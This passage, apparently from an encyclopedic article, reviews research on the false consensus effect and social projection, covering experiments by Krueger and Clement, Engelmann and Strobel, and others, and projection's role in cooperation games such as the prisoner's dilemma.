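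Students were even more conservative when the sample was made up of people. After 20 strangers had all agreed to wear the board, students who would have worn it themselves estimated that 67% of Stanford students would agree, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. Under the equal-probability prior, the correct figures are about 96% and 91%. If only 52% of Stanford students were willing, the chance of meeting 20 in a row who agreed would be about two in a million. The students' largest error by far was therefore ignoring the strangers. Perhaps some of them doubted that the 20 were a random sample. That would be a sensible reaction to such an unlikely run, and it would also justify the wide gap between the two groups' estimates.

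Conservatism also makes the persistent gap harder to interpret. Each student gave four estimates in a row. If one starts at 60% and another at 40%, and both are slow to revise, they will stay nearly 20 points apart whether or not they think their own answers are special. The gap alone is therefore not enough to distinguish egocentrism from slow revision.

The stronger evidence is how students treated a single observation. Seeing one chip didn't change the typical student's estimate, and learning about one stranger produced no reliable change. Yet students who differed in their own choice gave estimates 20 points apart. If people projected because they understood what a sample of one is worth, they should have shown the same understanding with chips, where the problem is simpler and the instructions spell out the assumptions. Dawes showed that the result of projection agrees with Bayes's rule,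 but the chip results are good evidence that people don't reach it by anything like Bayesian reasoning.

### The egocentrism hypothesis

Krueger and Clement explain excessive projection with the egocentrism hypothesis, the idea that people treat information about themselves as special rather than as one observation among others. When someone has no other information, this habit happens to produce estimates close to the Bayesian ones. As she learns more, she should give her own answer less weight, but she keeps giving it as much as before. The hypothesis therefore predicts that errors will be small at first and grow as people get more information.

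Krueger and Clement admit that their evidence reveals little about the mechanism, and they offer some possible explanations. One is that a person doesn't experience herself as a random draw, because she knows so much about herself and knew it before any sampling began. Another is that her own reaction to a question comes to mind at once, while she has to wait to hear about other people's. Finally, she may assume automatically that most people are like her, perhaps as a remnant of early childhood. This last explanation is speculation, and they didn't test it in any of the three experiments.

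Later research by Krueger fits the idea that people project without carefully judging how typical they are. Brown University (2000) describes a study in which students indicated which of 24 desirable and undesirable traits applied to themselves and to their social group. Those who considered themselves neat or witty tended to think the group was too. But when Krueger asked whether they were typical college students, most said no. These views can be consistent, since a student can be unusual overall but ordinary in most traits. Still, a student who sincerely thinks she is atypical has less reason to use herself as a guide to the group.

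Krueger and Clement acknowledge two gaps in their 1994 evidence. First, it is mostly correlational, so people's estimates might have influenced their choices. Krueger and Clement doubt this, because students who had first read about the 20 willing strangers were not significantly more willing to wear the board themselves (43% against 31%). But that difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so it doesn't rule out an influence. Second, students always saw the question, and could silently answer it, before they learned anybody else's answer. Their own answer might have carried more weight because it came first.

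Clement and Krueger (2000), in *The primacy of self‐referent information in perceptions of social consensus*, found that answering a question for oneself makes it easier to estimate how others will answer. Estimating others' answers also makes it easier to answer for oneself, but to a lesser extent. This suggests that people's own answers influence their estimates of others more than those estimates influence their own answers. In a second experiment, people again relied more on their own answers than on another person's, regardless of which answer came first or whether the other person was anonymous or described in some personal detail.

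That makes order an unlikely explanation for the unequal weights, but people may still have a good reason for them. A student who would refuse to wear a sandwich board knows why she would refuse and can judge whether her reasons are common. All she knows about the stranger is a yes or a no. She may learn more from her own answer than from one chip drawn from an urn, and a fair comparison has to account for this. No one in the 1994 experiments actually had to wear a board, and no one could earn money for an accurate estimate. Later researchers changed both conditions.

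## Whether people weigh their own response more than a stranger's

Dawes and Krueger agree that a person's own answer is evidence about other people. They disagree about whether people treat it as one answer among many or give it extra weight because it is theirs. The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel use a stricter definition, under which a consensus effect is false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same population.

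This definition avoids the main difficulty with the 1977 studies, which is that nobody knows what the students believed beforehand. Suppose four people each choose yes or no, then all learn that three chose yes and one chose no, so they have the same four observations. If they started with similar beliefs and weigh the four choices equally, the person who chose no should give the same estimate as the others. A researcher can therefore test whether people's estimates lean toward their own choices without working out the warranted gap.

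By this test, Krueger and Clement had already found a truly false consensus effect in their experiment with one stranger, where students leaned toward their own answers by 12 points. But the stranger was made up, and the students earned nothing for accuracy.

### Real choices and paid estimates

In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) ran five sessions with 16 people in each. Participants made 16 simple choices, such as whether to take their payment straight after the experiment or a month later with 10% interest. For half of these choices, each person saw what four randomly selected participants had chosen and then estimated, for money, how the remaining eleven had chosen.

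Participants used their own choice as a guide, but in all five sessions they gave it less weight than another participant's. When participants had no information about others, Engelmann and Strobel could not detect a false consensus effect.

Showing people a list of others' choices just before asking them about other people's choices is a strong hint to use the list. In a further experiment at the University of Bonn in late 2002, Engelmann and Strobel therefore varied how easy the information was to find. The figures here come from their 2004 working paper, and the published version, *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), has the same conclusions.

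The 128 students sat in sessions of 16, divided into anonymous groups of four. Each started with €10 and decided whether to hold a lottery, which took €2 from every member of the group and paid €10 to one of them at random. Each student then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery. An exactly correct estimate earned €15.

In one version, the computer told students how many of their groupmates had chosen a lottery. In another, students saw only their own payoff, but they could work out the number from its last digit. If one person in the group chose a lottery, everyone finished with €8 or €18, and if two did, everyone finished with €6, €16 or €26. A student who had chosen a lottery and finished with €16 could tell that exactly one groupmate had chosen one too. In a third version, students first guessed their three groupmates' choices, earning €5 for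 a correct guess, and then the computer told them the choices.

Only groups in which members chose differently can show a lean. In the table, a positive lean means students who chose the lottery gave higher estimates than groupmates who did not. The averages are calculated from the group results in the working paper.

| What students learned about their group | Mixed groups leaning toward own choice | Average lean (out of 12 people) |
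|---|---|---|
| Choices stated | 1 of 9 | −1.5 |
| Choices stated after a first guess | 1 of 6 | −1.2 |
| Own payoff only | 10 of 10 | +3.7 |

When the computer stated the choices, students' estimates usually leaned away from their own choice. Five of the groups in the first row had three members who chose the lottery and one who refused. The refuser saw that all three others had chosen it, while each chooser saw two others who had chosen it and one who had refused. On average, refusers estimated 9.6 lottery choices out of 12 and choosers 8.5, as expected if both relied mainly on the other three people. Students still gave their own choice some weight. Engelmann and Strobel describe the attitude as "others are like me, but others are more like others than I am". The reversal is borderline significant in the first version alone and clearer when they combine the two versions with stated choices.

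When students saw only their payoff, all ten mixed groups leaned toward their own choices. The estimates suggest that these students could have worked out their groupmates' choices but didn't. On average, those who had chosen the lottery expected 74% of the others to choose it, and those who had refused expected 42%. In the third version, students' first guesses, made before they learned anything about anyone else, were almost the same, averaging 74% and 41%. Both gaps are close to the 33 points that Dawes's benchmark allows under complete ignorance.

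Students who saw only their payoff mostly seem to have skipped the calculation rather than tried it and got it wrong. They spent less time on the estimate (59 seconds, against 77 when the computer stated the choices). Only 11 of these 48 students mentioned using the number of lotteries in their group, and 10 of the 11 had worked that number out correctly.

Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the cause is a failure to process information that isn't prominent, rather than egocentrism. On their account, people reason fairly sensibly from whatever they notice, and they always notice their own choice.

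But knowing the choices did not make students more accurate. When the choices were stated, 6 of 48 students gave exactly the right number and the average miss was 3.1 people, compared with 10 of 48 and 2.7 people when students were given only the payoff. These differences are small and could be chance, but Engelmann and Strobel suspect that students trusted the stated choices too much. Three groupmates are a small sample, and an unusual group will mislead anyone who relies on it heavily. So people can stop favoring their own choice and still weigh the evidence badly.

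### Why the experiments disagree

Prominence explains the difference between the Bonn versions, but it can't explain the 1994 results. Krueger and Clement told students the stranger's answer, so the students had nothing to work out, and they still gave their own answer about twice as much weight.

Payment is one obvious difference. Payment alone doesn't remove the lean, since the Bonn students who saw only their payoff could also win €15, but it may encourage people to use the information they are given. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and Potters (2007), in *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages and the Consensus Effect*, tested payment and information separately and together. They asked 1,454 members of a Dutch survey panel how fair it would be to restrict a tax break for homeowners, and what the panel's average answer would be. Some respondents first had to weigh six arguments about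 the policy, and some competed for a €100 prize for the most accurate estimate.

The arguments and the prize reduced the consensus effect only when combined. Perhaps the unpaid students in the 1994 study had too little reason to think about what a stranger's answer implied. The Dutch study supports this only indirectly, because it gave people arguments rather than other people's answers, and a smaller gap isn't necessarily closer to the warranted one.

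At Bonn, the other people were also real participants in the same session, and their choices affected everyone's earnings. In 1994, the strangers were invented or imaginary. A student who doubts that a stranger exists, or that the experimenter picked him at random, has good reason to discount the stranger's answer.

The target population differed too. The Bonn students saw a random or nearly random sample of the people they had to predict. In the sandwich board experiment, the imagined strangers came from Stanford, the target population, but the students did not. The strangers' choices should therefore have been more useful than the students' own, which makes the 1994 result harder to defend.

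The choices may also matter. Someone who says that criticism hurts her terribly knows how that feels and may have seen it in friends, but she has less experience to draw on when guessing how others would respond to a €2 lottery. A few Bonn students also said they refused the lottery because they expected others to choose it, which would weaken any tendency to guess that others chose as they did. Engelmann and Strobel think this mattered little, because the first guesses in the third version still showed a strong consensus effect. Since the 1994 and Bonn experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

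The phrase "the same total information" is also a problem, because an experimenter can equalize what people learn in the laboratory but not what they have learned from their friends. Galesic and colleagues asked people to estimate how common each characteristic was in the country, and also among the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. The gaps between the estimates of people with and without a characteristic were similar for the two questions, with a correlation of .89 across the ways of measuring them. In their model, people estimate the population from the acquaintances they can recall, and their own answer has no separate effect. In simulations, a 20-point difference between the two groups' acquaintances was enough to produce a consensus effect.

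Some of that correlation probably comes from the wording, since each person answered both questions in the same format. People may also project onto their acquaintances. But if people who choose differently do know different kinds of people, part of the 12-point lean in 1994 could be a reasonable result of their experience. Such differences can't explain why the lean disappeared at Bonn, where students presumably had like-minded friends too.

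### From bias to rule of thumb

The subtitle of Krueger and Clement's 1994 paper calls the effect "an ineradicable and egocentric bias". In his later research, Krueger continued to claim that projection is egocentric, but viewed its results much more favorably. In 2000, Clement and Krueger still found that people favored their own answers, whichever answer came first. This makes it unlikely that the Bonn students favored their groupmates' choices merely because they learned those choices last.

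Robbins and Krueger's (2005) meta-analysis of 48 studies, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, found that people project strongly onto groups they belong to and only weakly onto others. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, report that the average correlation in this meta-analysis between how people described themselves and how they described a group was .46 for their own group and .13 for an out-group.

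Much of this pattern is sensible, because a person's own traits are better evidence about a group she belongs to than about one she doesn't. People also projected more strongly onto their own groups when those groups were created in the laboratory than when they were real social categories. That agrees with the formula for the warranted gap, because people know almost nothing about a group that an experimenter has just invented.

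Some of the difference between groups is harder to justify. If an experimenter divides strangers at random, a person's traits are equally good evidence about both halves. Yet Riketta and Sacramento cite experiments with newly created groups in which people projected onto their own group but not significantly onto the other. In two experiments that Riketta and Sacramento ran, people judged an out-group to be more like themselves when the groups were cooperating than when they were competing. Differences in how similar the two groups seemed did not explain this.

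Self-interest seems to have some influence too. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, describe studies in which people rated themselves and then a partner in a joint task. They projected their traits onto the partner only when success was likely and they believed their own characteristics were responsible for it. Someone who was just inferring from a sample of one would have no reason to make these distinctions.

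By 2007 Krueger was describing projection as a heuristic that lets people make quick and reasonably accurate predictions, though he still regarded it as largely automatic. This was a change of emphasis more than a retraction, because even excessive projection can improve accuracy, but it brought him closer to Dawes. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) cite Dawes's argument that even a sample of one deserves some weight, and find it particularly compelling when people have little other information.

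### Projection and cooperation

Krueger also came to think that projection helps people cooperate. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets €8 if both cooperate and €2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets €10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays €2 more whatever the other person does, so it is the rational choice under standard game theory, but many people cooperate in experiments.

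Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, argues that these people may be pursuing their own interests. A player who projects thinks the other person will probably make the same choice she does. Suppose she puts the chance of a match at two thirds, as Dawes's benchmark suggests. If she cooperates, she expects 2/3 × €8, or €5.33. If she defects, she expects 2/3 × €2 + 1/3 × €10, or €4.67. By this reasoning she should cooperate.

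Whether she should cooperate depends on how much she projects. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if she puts the chance of a match above 62.5%. If her prior knowledge is equivalent to ten evenly split answers, the correct figure is 55%, and she should defect. Some people might therefore cooperate only because they project too much.

The chance she needs also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid €6 and mutual defection €4, it would be 83%. In *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* (2013), Krueger counts it in the theory's favor that it correctly predicts how cooperation changes with the payoffs. But many other theories would also predict less cooperation when cooperating brings a smaller benefit.

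The main objection is that a player's choice is evidence about the other player's choice but does not cause it. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Krueger quotes, called this kind of thinking magical because "the tail believes it can wag the dog". Krueger replies that his theory treats a player's choice only as evidence and doesn't require anyone to believe that she can influence the other player. A player who expects a match sees two likely outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers the first.

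This reply explains how someone could cooperate without believing in magic, but it doesn't show that she should. Suppose she notices that she is inclined to cooperate and concludes that the other player has a two-thirds chance of cooperating too. If that chance is now fixed, cooperating still brings her €5.33 on average, but defecting brings €7.33. Krueger could answer that the evidence lies in her final decision. If she talks herself into defecting, other people like her have probably done the same. Even so, changing her mind wouldn't change theirs. Experiments can show whether people reason as Krueger describes, but they can't settle this dispute about what makes a choice rational.

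There is some evidence that people weigh their own response more than a stranger's. Toma and Woltin cite studies by Krueger and Melissa Acevedo in which people who projected more were more likely to cooperate. This doesn't show that projection causes cooperation, since Vanberg showed that choices and beliefs can be correlated without either depending on the other.

Krueger, Ullrich and Chen studied a game in which each player does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. In one version, a player who volunteers receives one imaginary electric shock. A player who doesn't volunteer receives none if the other player does, and two if neither does. Anyone who thinks the other player is more likely than not to volunteer should therefore not volunteer. Across studies with more than 1,000 participants, people who volunteered still tended to expect the other player to volunteer, and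 people volunteered more than their expectations justified.

Krueger's theory can account for this. Someone who sees a two-thirds chance of a match expects 1.33 shocks if she holds back and one if she volunteers. But kindness could produce the same behavior. In a classroom study of 250 students, 87% volunteered when they imagined playing with the person closest to them, and 68% when they imagined a distant acquaintance.
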